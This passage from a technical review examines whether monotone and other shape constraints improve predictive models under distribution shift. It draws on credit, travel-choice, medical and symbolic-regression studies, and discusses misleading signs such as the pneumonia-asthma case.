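Only the data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, provide a test on a later period. Koklev trained on loans issued from 2007 to 2015 and tested on 225,277 loans issued in 2017 and 2018, leaving out 2016 to keep the periods apart. The other four splits were random.

On the later loans, the constraints lowered the AUC by about 0.1% with XGBoost and CatBoost and made no measurable difference with LightGBM. They improved CatBoost's Brier score by 0.2%, the only statistically significant gain in the benchmark. Since the constrained CatBoost model ranked borrowers slightly worse, the improvement probably came from the level of its predicted probabilities, which the AUC doesn't measure.

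To estimate margins of error, Koklev drew 1,000 random resamples of the test cases and compared both models on each. This shows whether a result would hold for other loans from the same two years, but not for other years or after retraining. With so many test loans, even tiny differences are statistically significant. For example, the 95% interval for CatBoost's gain runs from 0.17% to 0.24%.

The constraints reduced performance least on the only shifted test, but this is weak evidence that constraints help most under shift. The reduction was almost as small on Give Me Some Credit, where the test data were not shifted and Koklev constrained twice as many features. Both datasets are very large, and that alone could explain the small reductions.

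A rough calculation shows why the size of the training set matters. If the Lending Club training loans were spread evenly over 40 bands of credit score, each band would contain about 20,700 loans. With a default rate of 20%, chance would typically move a band's observed rate by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points if each band contained 200 loans. An unconstrained model trained on this much data will therefore rarely break a true rule about credit scores by much, which leaves little for a constraint to correct. In Koklev's plots for XGBoost, the unconstrained model's curve for credit score has only small wiggles.

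The benchmark also doesn't measure how much the constraints reduce performance on loans from the training period, which is needed for comparison. Koklev could have held out a random sample of the 2007 to 2015 loans and tested the same models on it. Repeating both tests with only a few thousand training loans would show whether the constraints help when the fitted models are noisier.

The later loans may also differ in how features relate to default. Lending Club's loans ran for three or five years, and the dataset includes only loans that ended in default or full repayment. If the records stop soon after 2018, most of the test loans must have ended early. The test would then combine covariate shift with concept shift.

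The constraints reduced AUC most on the Polish bankruptcy data. Koklev suggests that the number of constrained features relative to the number of examples may determine the size of the reduction. The German data don't fit this well. They have 5.7 constrained features per 1,000 training examples and the Polish data have 5.6, but the average reduction in AUC was 0.3% on the German data and 2.4% on the Polish data. The German test set has only 300 cases, though, so the true reduction there could be much larger.

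### Reversed constraints

Koklev also trained XGBoost models with every constraint reversed. On the Lending Club data, for example, the predicted risk could never fall as a borrower's credit score rose. The reversed constraints lowered AUC by an average of 8.6% across the five datasets, compared with 0.9% for the correct constraints.

| Dataset | AUC price, correct constraints | AUC price, reversed constraints |
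|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 2.3% | about 3.7% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 0.1% | 9.7% |

If risk falls as the credit score rises, a model whose predicted risk can only increase with the score will perform best when the score has little effect on its predictions. The drop in AUC from a reversed constraint therefore reflects how much useful information the constrained features contain. For a model with an AUC of 0.70, a relative drop of 9.7% would remove about a third of its advantage over random guessing.

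The Lending Club result also suggests that the rules still held in the later period. If the relation between credit score and default had reversed by 2017, the reversed constraint would have helped. But the result doesn't show that correct constraints protect a model against shift, because the unconstrained model had already learned the right directions from the earlier loans.

On the Polish data, reversing the constraints made little difference, so some of the original rules may have been wrong or too strict. Company accounts yield many overlapping ratios, such as profit to assets and profit to sales, and it is hard to say how the prediction should change when one of them rises and the other 63 stay fixed. Koklev attributes the large loss in performance under both the original and the reversed constraints to the structure of the features.

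### Air pollution, traffic and borrowed puzzles

*Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* includes three tests on later data. One is the puzzle-library test described earlier, in which the feature constraints applied to past loan times. The other two are on air pollution in Beijing and travel times on driving routes. The researchers didn't think any feature in those two tasks should be monotone, so those tests can't show whether feature constraints help.

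All of the tests do provide evidence on another shape constraint. The models took the desired quantile as an input, along with the usual features. For traffic, with an input of 0.9, the model predicts the time within which 90% of similar trips would finish. This time cannot be shorter than the time for 80% of trips, so the prediction should never fall as the quantile rises. This rule follows from the definition of a quantile, so it holds in every period and place.

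The table shows how much each constraint changed the loss of the same kind of lattice model, averaged over 99 quantiles. The researchers added the feature constraints to models that already obeyed the quantile rule.

| Task | Training examples | Test data | Quantile rule | Feature constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | 252,481 | Later period | −2.1% | – |
| Traffic | 1,000 | Later period | −0.1% | – |
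| Borrowed puzzles | 936 | Later period | −3.4% | −7.2% |
| Wine ratings | 84,641 | Matched | −1.0% | −1.3% |

The quantile rule helped most on the puzzles, which had little training data and a later test period. The same was true of traffic, but the gain there was only 0.1%. The gain on air pollution is within the margin of error. So a true rule, a small training set and a later test period don't guarantee a noticeable gain.

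The puzzle data also show that other restrictions can help under shift. In a separate experiment, the researchers required the predicted quantiles to be about right within each of three groups of members, including new members. If the model predicted that 90% of loans would be returned by a certain day, that had to be roughly true of each group in the training data. This requirement is not a shape constraint, because whether a model satisfies it depends on the data.

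The requirement lowered the loss on the puzzles by 3.1%. The researchers suggest it helped because the test data contained more new members, whose loans are hard to predict. A similar requirement for each region raised the loss on the later air pollution data by 1.5%.

### From cheap trips to expensive ones

A study of travel surveys gives clearer evidence that shift can increase the benefit of a constraint. Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, predicted whether people in Chicago and London would drive, take public transport, or walk or cycle. They split 10,000 trips from each city in two ways. The matched split was random. For the shifted split, they sorted the trips by cost (driving cost in Chicago and apparently public transport cost in London) and tested on the most expensive fifth. Both splits had 7,000 training trips and 2,000 test trips, so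 training set size can't explain a difference between them, whereas it could in the Play Store experiment.

The constraint was that making a mode of transport slower or more expensive should not make people more likely to choose it. Feng and colleagues imposed it on ordinary deep networks by penalising slopes of the wrong sign. They chose the penalty's weight using validation data from the same distribution as the training data.

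They applied the same penalty to TasteNets, an existing type of model that uses a small network to estimate how much a traveller cares about time and cost from that person's characteristics. They also trained TasteNets with a hard constraint that made the effects of time and cost always negative.

The error measure is log loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the traveller's actual choice. Confident mistakes raise it sharply. The table shows how much each constraint changed log loss, averaged over ten training runs. The penalty in the table applies to the slopes of the predicted probabilities.

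| City | Test data | Deep network, penalty | TasteNet, penalty | TasteNet, hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Matched | −0.6% | 0.0% | +0.1% |
| Chicago | Shifted | −8.3% | +26.1% | +34.3% |
| London | Matched | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.5% |
| London | Shifted | −2.4% | −4.2% | −5.8% |

The penalty helped the deep networks more on the shifted data in both cities. Each of these two gains is a little over twice its standard error across the training runs. Two other versions of the penalty lowered the log loss on the shifted data by 9% and 14% in Chicago and by 2% to 3% in London.

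The unconstrained deep networks responded to cost in the wrong direction mostly where they had no training data, as expected from the argument about sparse regions, and the penalty corrected most of these errors. In Chicago, the unconstrained network responded in the right direction for 89% of trips in the matched test but only 32% in the shifted test. With the penalty, the shares were 99% and 86%. In London, the unconstrained network's share fell from 95% in the matched test to 19% in the shifted test, where the penalty raised it to 97%.

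The penalty mainly improved the network's predicted probabilities. In Chicago, it raised the share of expensive trips classified correctly only from 78.3% to 78.8%, but it raised the geometric mean of the probabilities given to travellers' actual choices from 51% to 54%. The penalty therefore seems to have lowered the probabilities that the network gave to some of its wrong predictions.

Feng and colleagues also tested smaller training sets without a shift. With 800 training trips and a random split, the same penalty lowered the log loss by 1.9% in Chicago and raised it by 1.9% in London. So for these networks, the shift increased the benefit more than cutting the training set to about a ninth of its size did.

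But the constraints made the Chicago TasteNet much worse on the shifted data. The unconstrained model already responded to cost in the right direction for every test trip, so the constraints had no cost violations to correct. They also covered travel times, and may have changed how the model used those.

Feng and colleagues found that TasteNets with the hard constraint behaved much like a classical logit model, in which time and cost have fixed linear effects. The logit model also did badly on expensive trips in Chicago, with a log loss 36% above the unconstrained TasteNet's. The constraint may therefore have hurt the TasteNet by making it resemble the logit model. For both types of model, the constraints barely changed performance on matched data and changed it much more on shifted data, though not always for the better.

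This shift was also artificial. Feng and colleagues trained and tested within the same city, although they compare the shift to using evidence from one city to plan transport in another. In Chicago, the average driving cost rose from $7 in the training data to $16 in the test data, and no training trip cost more than the cheapest test trip. Training and test data from different cities or years usually overlap more.

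It's also unclear whether the direction of the slopes mattered or whether any penalty on steep slopes would have helped. Feng and colleagues tried an ordinary penalty on the size of the slopes, and it didn't improve predictions on matched data in Chicago. They didn't report its results for the expensive trips.

### Studies with random splits only

Other recent work on travel demand doesn't test constraints under shift. Salvadé and Hillel (2026), in *ParamBoost*, trained a model that adds up a smooth curve for each feature. They split the full London survey of 81,086 trips, apparently at random, into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

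Salvadé and Hillel required each travel mode to become less attractive as its cost, travel time, number of transfers or congestion increased, which raised the log loss by 0.7%, from 0.6744 to 0.6792. Adding rules about the curvature of these effects brought it back down to 0.6757. Most of these rules required each extra minute or pound to matter less than the last. For bus and rail travel times, they required the opposite curvature because the data didn't support their original assumption. The final model's log loss was therefore only 0.2% higher than that of the model without either set of rules, but this comparison used matched training and test data.

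Salim and colleagues also used a random split. Each of their 67,498 ride-hailing examples gives the total number of trips between two areas over five months, so they could not have tested on a later month without going back to the original records. Their results depend on the measure of error. For the convolutional network, the best penalty weight lowered the mean squared error but raised the mean absolute error for all five constrained features.

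In medicine, the natural test is to train a model on patients from some hospitals and use it at others. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, had data that would allow such a test, but split it at random. They predicted whether 85,432 American men treated for prostate cancer would survive for ten years. After surveying five clinicians, they required that predicted survival never rise when any of nine of the 23 features increased. These nine included age, cancer stage and the level of PSA, a blood protein that is often high in men with prostate cancer.

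In one study, researchers trained XGBoost models with and without constraints on random samples of 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 samples of each size, and tested every model on the same 17,087 patients. The constraints improved the average AUC with 100 or 200 training patients. With 300 or more, the constrained and unconstrained models did about equally well.

The two models made different predictions despite their equal scores. As the training sets grew, the average difference between their predictions for the same patient shrank, then levelled off above zero. When Vallon and colleagues trained on all 68,345 patients, both models had an AUC of 0.77. Even then, the unconstrained model sometimes predicted better survival at a higher cancer stage or PSA level. These violations occurred both where training data were plentiful and where they were sparse, so noise in sparse regions can't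 explain all of them. The two models could therefore perform differently on other patients, even though they did equally well in the random test.

Vallon and colleagues excluded patients whose ten-year outcome was unknown and applied several other filters, which left a healthier group than the original database. The average PSA level was 9.9 among the patients they kept and 13.1 in the full database, so a hospital that used the model for all its prostate cancer patients would probably see more severe cases than the model was trained on. The records include each hospital's location, so the researchers could train on some regions and test on others, as the wildfire study did with separate map blocks.

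## What if the constraint is wrong or the relationship changes?

A shape constraint helps when the training data show the wrong direction and the constraint imposes the direction that holds in the test data. If the training data already show the right direction, the constraint does nothing. A wrong constraint does harm, and one that was correct during training gives no protection if the relationship later reverses.

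### Four cases

Suppose a model predicts y = sx from one feature x, with the slope s constrained to be at least 0. Suppose also that there is enough training data for the unconstrained model to learn the training slope exactly. If that slope is negative, the constrained model learns the closest allowed slope, which is 0. The table compares both predictions with the true value at x = 2.

| Case | Training slope | Test slope | Squared error, unconstrained | Squared error, constrained |
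|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and rule agree | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Training data mislead | −0.3 | +1 | 6.76 | 4 |
| Rule is wrong | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Relation reverses | +1 | −0.5 | 9 | 9 |

When the training data are misleading, the unconstrained model predicts −0.6, the constrained model predicts 0, and the true value is 2. The constraint removes about 40% of the squared error. It corrects the sign of the slope but gives no information about its size, so most of the error remains.

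The training data look the same whether the rule is wrong or the data are misleading. Test data from the same distribution would show a slope of −0.3 in both cases, so the constraint would appear to increase the error by 0.36 even if the rule holds where the model will be used. To tell the two cases apart, the builder has to know why the slope is negative.

Noise can also produce a wrong slope. If the true slope is +1 everywhere but a few noisy training examples suggest −0.3, the constraint helps on matched data too, because fresh examples follow the true slope. If the whole training distribution has the wrong slope, the constraint hurts on matched data and helps only on shifted data. A constraint can therefore help more under shift either because the test data contain more inputs that were rare in training or because the training distribution has a misleading slope that the test distribution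 doesn't share.

A relationship can also change without reversing. If the slope falls from +1 to +0.2, both models predict 2 where the true value is 0.4. The constraint holds throughout but makes no difference to the predictions.

### The asthma example

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model, made of readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that this pattern was truly in the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek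 care sooner.

The team found the pattern again in 2015 when it trained a model that adds up curves for single features and pairs of features, using data on 14,199 patients and 46 features. A model that uses the pattern does well on held-out patients from the same records, since they received the same care as the training patients, but it would be dangerous if a hospital used it to decide whom to send home.

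The rule "asthma never lowers the risk" is false if the model is supposed to predict the risk of death under the usual care, but true if it is supposed to predict the risk for a patient who stays at home. The records contain outcomes under the usual care, but the hospital's decision depends on the risk at home.

Caruana and colleagues did not fit a constrained model, but we can work out roughly what a constraint would have done. In a simple additive model, it would have raised the effect of asthma from negative to zero, so that otherwise identical patients with and without asthma had the same predicted risk. Setting the effect to zero is one of two repairs they suggest. Asthma would no longer lower the predicted risk, but the prediction would still be too low for patients with asthma, because without hospital care they are at much higher risk than others. The other repair is for an expert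 to set a positive effect by hand.

A constraint on asthma alone might not stop the model from underestimating the risk for patients with asthma. The features also included wheezing, which many people with asthma have. If training can't lower the predicted risk for asthma, it may lower the predicted risk for wheezing instead. The model would still satisfy the constraint, which only compares patients who are identical except for asthma.

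A constraint also protects only against errors that somebody anticipated. The 2015 model predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The original project hadn't noticed either pattern, and had rejected neural networks, its most accurate models, because nobody could tell what else they had learned.

A change in care could also reverse the relation after training. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives revised treatment protocols as an example of concept shift. If the training records dated from before hospitals sent patients with asthma to intensive care, both models would learn that asthma raises the risk, and both would overestimate that risk once the new protocol began.

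### How a sign reverses

To put numbers on the earlier example of central flats and suburban houses, suppose that 10 m² of extra floor area adds €20,000 to a house's price if its distance from the centre stays the same, and each extra kilometre takes off €10,000. In the training city, houses that are 10 m² larger are on average 3 km farther out. A linear model that includes only floor area then learns a slope of

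20 − 10 × 3 = −10,

or €10,000 less for every extra 10 m². In a town where large houses are equally common at all distances, the same model would need a slope of +20.

Suppose a feature x has effect b when another factor u stays fixed, u has effect c, and u rises by d on average when x rises by one unit. A linear model without u learns the slope b + cd for x. With b = 1, c = −1.3 and d = 1, the slope is −0.3, as in the table of four cases. If x and u are unrelated in the test data, d is 0 and the slope there is +1.

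A confounder is a factor that influences both the feature and the outcome. In the house example, location is a confounder because it affects both the size and price of houses. Intensive care isn't strictly a confounder, because it results from asthma instead of causing it, but leaving it out of the model changes the sign in the same way.

If the model includes distance, and the data contain houses of different sizes at the same distance, even an unconstrained model can learn that price rises with floor area. Recording the missing factor is a better remedy than adding a constraint, because the model can then learn the size of the effect as well as its sign.

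*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) simulates several environments in which the outcome rises with a feature but a hidden factor differs between environments. A linear model trained on the pooled data fitted a falling slope, as did three methods designed for distribution shift. Constraining the linear model's slope to be non-negative would only have made the line flat. Adding summary statistics of the feature in each environment, such as its mean, allowed the model to recover the rising slope. Adding a measured stand-in for the hidden factor improved predictions further.

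Adding a feature can also make a true rule false. For example, a rule about bedrooms may no longer hold once the model includes floor area. The builder therefore has to recheck every constraint whenever the set of features changes.

### How often does the relation change?

The misleading training data and the reversal in the table are both concept shifts for a model that sees only x, because the slope changes between training and test. A constraint can therefore be valuable or useless under concept shift.

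Two benchmarks from 2023 seemed to disagree about how often the relationship changes (concept shift) in tabular data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) collected 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with a shift such as a new region or type of school. Tuned boosted trees lost between 1.3 and 34.5 percentage points of accuracy on the shifted data. The loss was larger when the share of positive outcomes changed more (correlation 0.71), but it wasn't clearly related to the amount of concept shift. In an exploratory analysis, Gardner and colleagues found signs that covariate shift caused much of the remaining loss.

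Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied 169 pairs of training and test populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Most of the shifts were from one state or city to another. To separate the effect of changed inputs from that of a changed relation between inputs and outcome, they reweighted both populations towards the inputs they had in common. Any difference in accuracy that remains on this shared mix must come from a change in the relation, which is called concept shift. Concept shift accounted for more than half of the loss in 87% of the pairs, according to their results section (80% in their introduction).

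| Shift | Loss of accuracy | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |

The two benchmarks measured different things. Gardner and colleagues compared 15 tasks with one another, and a few tasks with large changes in the share of positive outcomes strongly influenced the result. Liu and colleagues broke down the loss within each pair, which is better evidence about causes, but they counted only pairs with large losses. Their only test on a later period had little concept shift, so the high percentages may apply mainly to moves between places. Their 2024 revision, retitled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, reached the same main conclusion.

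Newer benchmarks focus more on how well models cope with shift than on what causes it. Several test tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables so that they can make predictions for a new table without further training. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* that one such model did well under covariate shift but much worse under concept shift. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine of them on three TableShift tasks, and all did worse on the shifted data, by 0.003 to 0.060.

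The broadest recent benchmark, *Beyond IID* (2026), compares 11 models on 142 datasets, some of which test models on later periods or on unseen groups such as new hospitals. Foundation models ranked lower against traditional models when the test groups were new or the training set had more than 100,000 rows. Once the analysis accounted for size, testing on a later period made no significant difference to the rankings. This agrees with the finding that shifts between places are harder for models than shifts over time, but the benchmark result only covers how models rank against each other.

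Reddy and colleagues tried to measure the concept shift in eight TableShift datasets. Seven of their estimates are about 2, but their measure cannot exceed 1 for a yes-or-no outcome, so those values can't be right.

None of these studies measures how often a relationship reverses direction, which is what matters for a monotone constraint. A large concept shift can leave every direction unchanged. Liu and colleagues found that the relation between features and income differed most between California and Puerto Rico for college-educated people in business and education jobs. These people may well earn less in Puerto Rico, but income could still rise with education in both places. On Koklev's later loans, reversed constraints did much worse than correct ones, so those directions still held. The 87% is therefore not an estimate of how often constraints fail, and no benchmark seems to provide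 one.

### Checking a belief beforehand

The builder can start by writing the rule as a comparison that states which way the outcome should move if the feature changes and every other feature in the model stays the same. The builder can then ask how people respond to the feature. Doctors give more care to patients who look ill, and banks offer higher credit limits to customers who look safe. The records may therefore show fewer defaults among customers with higher limits, even if raising a given customer's limit would make default more likely.

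A constraint can also be wrong because of how the data were coded. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, which means nobody measured it or staff assumed it was normal. No recorded value lies between 40 and 120. A rule that risk falls as a very slow pulse rises towards normal would make medical sense, but here it would give patients with a normal pulse, coded as 0, a higher risk than those with a pulse of 20.

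The builder can then train an unconstrained model and plot its curves with margins of error. Caruana and colleagues' plots include three kinds of violation:

| Rule | What the curve shows | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death never falls with age | A drop above age 100 | Noise, as there are few patients over 95 |
| Risk of readmission never falls with outpatient visits | Lower risk at 100 to 200 visits a year | Many are dialysis patients under regular care |
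| Asthma never lowers the risk of death | Lower risk with asthma | Patients with asthma got more treatment |

A constraint would be useful for age but wrong for outpatient visits. It would be right for asthma if the hospital wants to know who can safely go home. The plots show the conflict, but someone who knows the subject has to explain it. According to the AAAS talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors on the pneumonia project worked out the reason when the team asked them about the rule.

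Another test is to fit the model separately in each region, hospital or year. In Reddy and colleagues' simulation, this would have shown a rising slope in every environment. A direction that is the same in every environment is more likely to hold in a new one. But if every hospital sends patients with asthma to intensive care, every hospital's data will have the same misleading sign.

An experiment can settle the question by changing the feature at random. An online shop can randomise its prices, but, as Caruana and colleagues point out, randomising patients' care just to get better training data is usually unethical.

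A small labelled sample from where the model will be used can also help check the direction of the relationship. Suppose the feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 4. With 100 examples, the standard error of the slope is 4/√100 = 0.4, so the sample can usually distinguish a slope of +1 from −0.3. This check needs far fewer examples than training a new model with many features.

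Research on other kinds of constraint also suggests that the builder needs to know how the data arose. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied rules that make an image model's internal features independent of irrelevant attributes such as colour. They proved that no single rule of this type suits every shift. They also tested models on images of digits, where the link between colour and label changed between the training and test data. A rule chosen to fit the cause of that link gave 70% accuracy, while three methods with other fixed rules got 29% to 50%.

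Checks have to continue after the model is in use, and they need outcomes as well as inputs. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested a detector that looks for changes in the inputs. Simulated concept shifts destroyed the model's accuracy, but the detector raised no more alarms than it did without a shift. Once outcomes are available, the method in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) can identify features whose relation to the outcome has changed, and the builder can check whether any of them are constrained. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) separates the performance loss due to covariate shift from the loss due to concept shift, then searches for subgroups with large losses, which could reveal a constraint that has failed only for some people.

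### When to use a soft constraint

Experts may still be unsure after all these checks, as with some of the weather features in the wildfire study. A soft constraint lets the data partly overrule a doubtful belief. In the one-feature example, suppose the average of x² in the training data is 1. A penalty of strength γ on negative slopes makes training minimise

(s + 0.3)² + γs²,

which gives s = −0.3/(1 + γ). With γ = 1, the slope is −0.15 and the prediction at x = 2 is −0.3.

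| Model | Squared error if the training data mislead | Squared error if the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 6.76 | 0 |
| Penalty, γ = 1 | 5.29 | 0.09 |
| Hard constraint | 4 | 0.36 |

The best choice depends on how confident the builder is. Let p be the probability that the rule is true in the test data, where the value at x = 2 is then 2 instead of −0.6. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is

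2p − 0.6(1 − p) = 2.6p − 0.6.

If p is at least 23%, this is zero or more, and the hard constraint is better than a penalty of any strength. In this example, a builder who thinks the rule is probably right should therefore impose it fully. But if the test slope would be only +0.1 when the rule is true, the threshold rises to 75%, so soft constraints are most useful when the rule is doubtful and the effect is weak.

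The travel surveys fit this pattern of smaller gains and smaller losses. On expensive trips, the penalty helped the TasteNet less than the hard constraint did in London and harmed it less in Chicago.

A fixed penalty has less influence as the training set grows if it is added to the total error instead of the average. This works well against noise, because a few odd sales can't override the rule but thousands of consistent ones can. But it works badly when the training distribution has the wrong slope. More records of patients with asthma in intensive care would only push the model further towards predicting that asthma is protective.

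In *Hedging on the Frontier*, Wegel, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) tested the rule that an AI model that does better than another on every benchmark in a set should also do better on a new task. They found that the rule nearly holds in real benchmark results, and designed a method for choosing between models with a guarantee that still applies when the rule fails badly. A similar method for shape constraints could compare the constrained and unconstrained models on a small labelled sample from the new population, and use the constrained one unless it did clearly worse.

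## What happens when inputs leave the training range?

A monotone model stays monotone outside the training range, which can help it rank cases correctly but doesn't make its predicted values accurate. When researchers compared errors outside the range with and without constraints, the constraints reduced errors for some kinds of model and increased them for others. Models without a monotonic constraint can also perform well there if they are smooth or add up simple curves.

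### Risk scores under stress

Each case in Tan's simulated risk data is a sequence of 24 exposures, such as how much of a credit limit a customer uses each month. In the shift test, the true risk depends on the highest exposure and on a weighted sum in which recent exposures count more, and the risk never falls when an exposure rises. Tan built a monotone network around the same two quantities and compared it with two unconstrained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time: a simple recurrent network (RNN) and an LSTM, which has a more elaborate memory. A fourth model was monotone in the sequence's sum, mean, maximum, minimum and last value.

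After training, Tan changed the test sequences in four ways, each at several levels of severity: multiplying every exposure by a constant, stretching only the high exposures, adding sudden spikes, and tripling the exposures of a random share of cases. The table gives the violations over all 16 test conditions, including the unshifted one, and the fall in AUC under the two changes that pushed inputs farthest from the training data.

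| Model | Violations | AUC lost, exposures × 8 | AUC lost, high exposures stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone network | 0 | 0.039 | 0.031 |
| Monotone model on five summaries | 0 | 0.000 | At most 0.003 |
| Unconstrained LSTM | 52,429 | 0.054 | 0.047 |
| Unconstrained RNN | 51,596 | 0.116 | 0.071 |

The RNN had 1,302 violations on the unshifted data, and the LSTM had 1,182. At those rates, they would have had about 21,000 and 19,000 across 16 conditions, so the shifts more than doubled the number of violations. Over three quarters of the violations came from multiplying or stretching the exposures.

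After either of these changes, the monotone network was about 0.015 ahead of the LSTM, which had matched it before, as expected if the constraint helps most under shift. However, the two models differ in more than the constraint. The monotone network had 548 parameters and was built to track the two kinds of quantity that produce the risk, while the LSTM had 12,961 parameters and had to learn those quantities from the data. Some of the advantage may come from that built-in structure.

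The model on five summaries shows how much structure can matter. It started 0.010 behind the monotone network but was 0.028 ahead when exposures were eight times as large. Both models are monotone, so the constraint cannot explain the difference. Multiplying every exposure by eight multiplies each summary by eight, so the cases keep the same order on every summary. An unconstrained model on the same summaries might have been just as stable, but Tan did not include one in this test.

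No model performed well when Tan tripled the exposures of half the cases. The monotone network's AUC fell to 0.775, and the others scored between 0.767 and 0.774. Tripling can raise a safe customer's exposures above those of a risky customer whose exposures did not change. If the safe customer's exposures are then higher at every step, a monotone model must give that customer at least as high a score as the risky one.

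### Scores that go flat

Tan also tested boosted trees with monotone constraints, using averages, maxima and other summaries of the exposures as features. A tree's prediction is constant beyond its last split, so many cases got the same score under extreme stress, while a network with strictly increasing output still ranked them.

Ties lower the AUC because a tied pair counts as half right. Suppose a shift pushes 60% of defaulters and 30% of other borrowers beyond the last split, so they all get the maximum score. Then 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the pairs that the AUC compares are tied. If a strictly increasing model would order 70% of those pairs correctly, the ties cost

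0.18 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.036

in AUC. If the shift pushed every case beyond the last split, the AUC would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

A strictly increasing model can also level off without losing the order. The function tanh, which Tan's network uses, approaches 1 but never stops rising. For example, tanh(3) is about 0.9951 and tanh(4) is about 0.9993. These values remain distinct in single-precision arithmetic, but tanh(10) rounds to exactly 1, so sufficiently extreme cases can end up tied in a network too.

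### The right order and the right value

In Tan's experiment, each case kept its outcome when the exposures changed, so about a quarter of the cases still had the bad outcome, as in training, when every exposure was eight times as large. It is as if a lender had started recording debts in a currency worth an eighth as much. Sorting customers by debt would still work, but a model that had learned how likely default is at each level of debt would predict too many defaults.

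Tan calls this covariate shift, but the relation between exposure and risk has changed as well as the inputs. A given exposure now goes with a lower risk than it did in training, and only the direction of the relation is the same. The predicted probabilities became less accurate under every type of shift, as Tan expected from the design.

The AUC results therefore concern only ranking. Ranking is enough for a lender that can check 100 applications and wants to start with the riskiest. But a lender that sets interest rates from the predicted chance of default needs accurate probabilities, and a monotone model can get these badly wrong while still satisfying its constraint.

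### Formulas that must obey a rule

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data, such as 3x² + log y. A common method, genetic programming, starts with random formulas and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. The resulting formulas can give very inaccurate predictions outside the training range, for example where a denominator reaches zero. In *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression*, Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2021) added monotonicity and other constraints to prevent such errors, and hoped the constraints would also make predictions more accurate.

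Their algorithms check each formula over a chosen range of inputs, which can extend beyond the data. They use interval arithmetic, which calculates limits on a formula's slope from the limits on its inputs. A formula that passes satisfies the constraint throughout the range, but the check can also reject formulas that satisfy it. For example, x³/3 − x²/2 is increasing for x between 1 and 3, because its slope, x² − x, is never negative there. Interval arithmetic treats x² as anything from 1 to 9 and x as anything from 1 to 3, as if they could vary separately. This gives a slope between −2 and 8, so the algorithm rejects the formula because the slope could be negative.

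Kronberger and colleagues tested the algorithms on 42 problems: 19 known formulas, each with and without noise, and four sets of real measurements. Basic genetic programming had lower test error without constraints on 27 problems, and a version that also fine-tuned the numbers in each formula did on 32. For one measure of the friction between plates, the constraints raised the basic version's error from 7.2% of the variance in the outcome to 10.0%.

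The test points for the known formulas and the friction data came from the same range as the training points, so the test errors don't measure extrapolation. To examine extrapolation, Kronberger and colleagues plotted the friction formulas over wider ranges of pressure and temperature. Many unconstrained formulas gave extreme values near zero temperature, while the constrained ones declined as the experts expected. The constrained formulas therefore look more plausible, but the researchers did not compare them with measurements from outside the training range, so we can't tell how accurate they are there.

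The researchers could not determine why accuracy fell. They suggest several possible reasons, including that interval arithmetic rejected good formulas, and that rejecting so many candidates slowed the search and left too little variety among the remaining formulas. A true rule can raise the error even on noise-free data, because training fails to find the best formula that satisfies it.

### Errors measured outside the range

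In *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models*, an overlapping team (Haider, de Franca and colleagues, 2021) then measured the missing errors using 13 formulas from physics textbooks, whose true values they could calculate anywhere. They trained on 100 points with four levels of noise, and took the constraints from the formulas. They tested on points from the training range and, separately, on points in the lowest or highest tenth of the inputs' ranges, which they had kept out of training.

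Haider and colleagues compared the best of five constrained methods with the best of three unconstrained ones. The constrained methods won 33 of 52 comparisons inside the training range. Outside it, where the test included three extra functions, they won only 22 of 64. But these comparisons mix different methods, and the constrained group had more chances to win. The table instead compares each method with its own constrained version on the 13 physics formulas, using the median errors Haider and colleagues report. Each cell shows the number of comparisons in which the constraints gave a lower, equal or higher error.

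| Method | Inside the range: lower / equal / higher | Outside the range: lower / equal / higher |
|---|---|---|
| Basic genetic programming | 21 / 3 / 28 | 19 / 3 / 30 |
| Genetic programming with fine-tuned numbers | 25 / 5 / 22 | 25 / 4 / 23 |
| Polynomials | 24 / 10 / 18 | 32 / 10 / 10 |

With genetic programming, the constraints did about equally well inside and outside the training range, but with polynomials they helped more often outside it. This is some of the clearer evidence that constraints help especially under shift, since both tests used the same formulas and number of training points. The 52 comparisons are not independent, though, because they use the same 13 formulas at four noise levels.

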